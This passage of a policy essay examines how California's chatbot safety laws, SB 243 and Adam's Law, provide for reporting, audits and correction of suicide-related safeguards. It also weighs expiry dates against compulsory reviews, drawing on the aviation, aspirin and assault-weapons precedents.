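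American aviation also has an investigator, the NTSB, that is separate from the regulator, the FAA. If the FAA did both jobs, its staff would sometimes have to report that their own rule had contributed to a crash. The NTSB can still be wrong, and the FAA was probably right to refuse its request for compulsory child seats. But the NTSB argued for them in public, and the FAA answered with figures that others could check.

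Accident investigators would be less likely to discover a harm like the one the FAA feared, because they start from a plane crash, and there is none when a family decides to drive instead. An investigator of chatbot safeguards would therefore need the power to study users who left or stopped confiding in the chatbot, as well as those who died during or after a conversation.

### What chatbot laws require

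California has gone further than most governments in requiring chatbot companies to report on their safeguards. From July 2027, under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies must report three things each year:

- how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year
- their procedures for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- their procedures for stopping chatbots from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

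The reports may include nothing else. Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the reports leave out what they measure.

A July 2025 draft would have required counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). The number of detections would have helped the public interpret the number of referrals. If a company detected 10,000 cases and issued 6,000 referrals, the public could see that at least 4,000 cases had not led to a referral. Nobody can tell from the referral count alone whether 6,000 is high or low.

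On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, which adds protections for children. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text. The table compares the two laws.

| What helps correct mistakes | Senate Bill 243 | Adam's Law |
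|---|---|---|
| Review or expiry date | None | None for the law itself, but companies must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Published results | Referral counts and descriptions of procedures | High-level summaries of independent audits |
| Outside access to data | None | Auditors see company documents, and the attorney general can request a full audit report for cause |
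| Separate investigator | None | None, but the public can send complaints to the attorney general |

Companies that already offer chatbots must complete their first audit by January 2029 and then have one every two years. Those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors must describe how a company tested whether its protections work, which could reveal useful evidence. But their main task is to check whether the company followed the law, so a company could pass even if its safeguards made children worse off.

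The law requires companies to assess only harms "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot". It also limits children to two hours of chatting a day unless a parent changes the setting. If a lonely teenager reaches the limit and turns to a more dangerous service, the harm comes from losing access to the first chatbot, so its maker apparently has no duty to assess that harm.

Researchers will also see less than an earlier version of the bill would have allowed. The June 2026 draft required yearly audits, an annual report by the attorney general and access for qualified researchers to anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill was too prescriptive and burdensome. The final law makes audits less frequent, drops the attorney general's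 report and the researcher access, and keeps full audit reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information.

One provision requires a company to keep relevant records for at least three years after it learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. Those records would help an independent investigator if California created one. At present, such records emerge mainly through lawsuits, and a settlement like Megan Garcia's can end a case before a court makes any findings.

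Companies can correct mistakes much faster than legislators. OpenAI, for example, restored GPT-4o soon after users protested. But it was responding to public complaints, and users harmed by a safeguard may leave without complaining. OpenAI publishes some test results, but no large chatbot company seems to have committed to withdrawing a safeguard if a specified measure of harm gets worse.

### The case against expiry dates

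Expiry dates give an industry repeated chances to get rid of a sound rule. A company can send lobbyists to every renewal debate, but the people the rule would save next year are unlikely to lobby for it because they don't know they will need it. In 1982 the aspirin industry helped delay a warning label that probably would have saved children. If the label had later needed renewal every five years, the industry could have opposed it again each time.

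A successful safeguard can also look unnecessary. Once Reye's syndrome had almost disappeared, a legislator deciding whether to renew the aspirin warning might have thought the disease was no longer a problem, even though the warning was probably one reason for its decline.

Legislators can also let a measure lapse without deciding whether it works. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic weapons was set to expire after ten years, and it ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Researchers had not settled by then whether it saved lives.

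Whether an expiry date does more good than harm depends on which rules it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of new safeguards each save 50 lives a year and the other 20% each cost 50. Expiry dates remove 60% of the harmful ones, which would otherwise stay. They then do more good than harm only if they remove less than 15% of the sound ones:

**(20% × 60%) ÷ 80% = 15%**

If lobbying removed a quarter of the sound safeguards, the expiry dates would cost lives overall.

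A compulsory review is safer than an expiry date for a measure with good evidence behind it, because the measure stays in force while officials examine it. By a fixed date, they must publish their reasons for keeping, changing or ending it. They could still approve it without examining it closely, so the review should include outside researchers and evidence about people the measure may have harmed. An expiry date is easier to justify for a restriction adopted within weeks of a death, before anyone knows whether it works.
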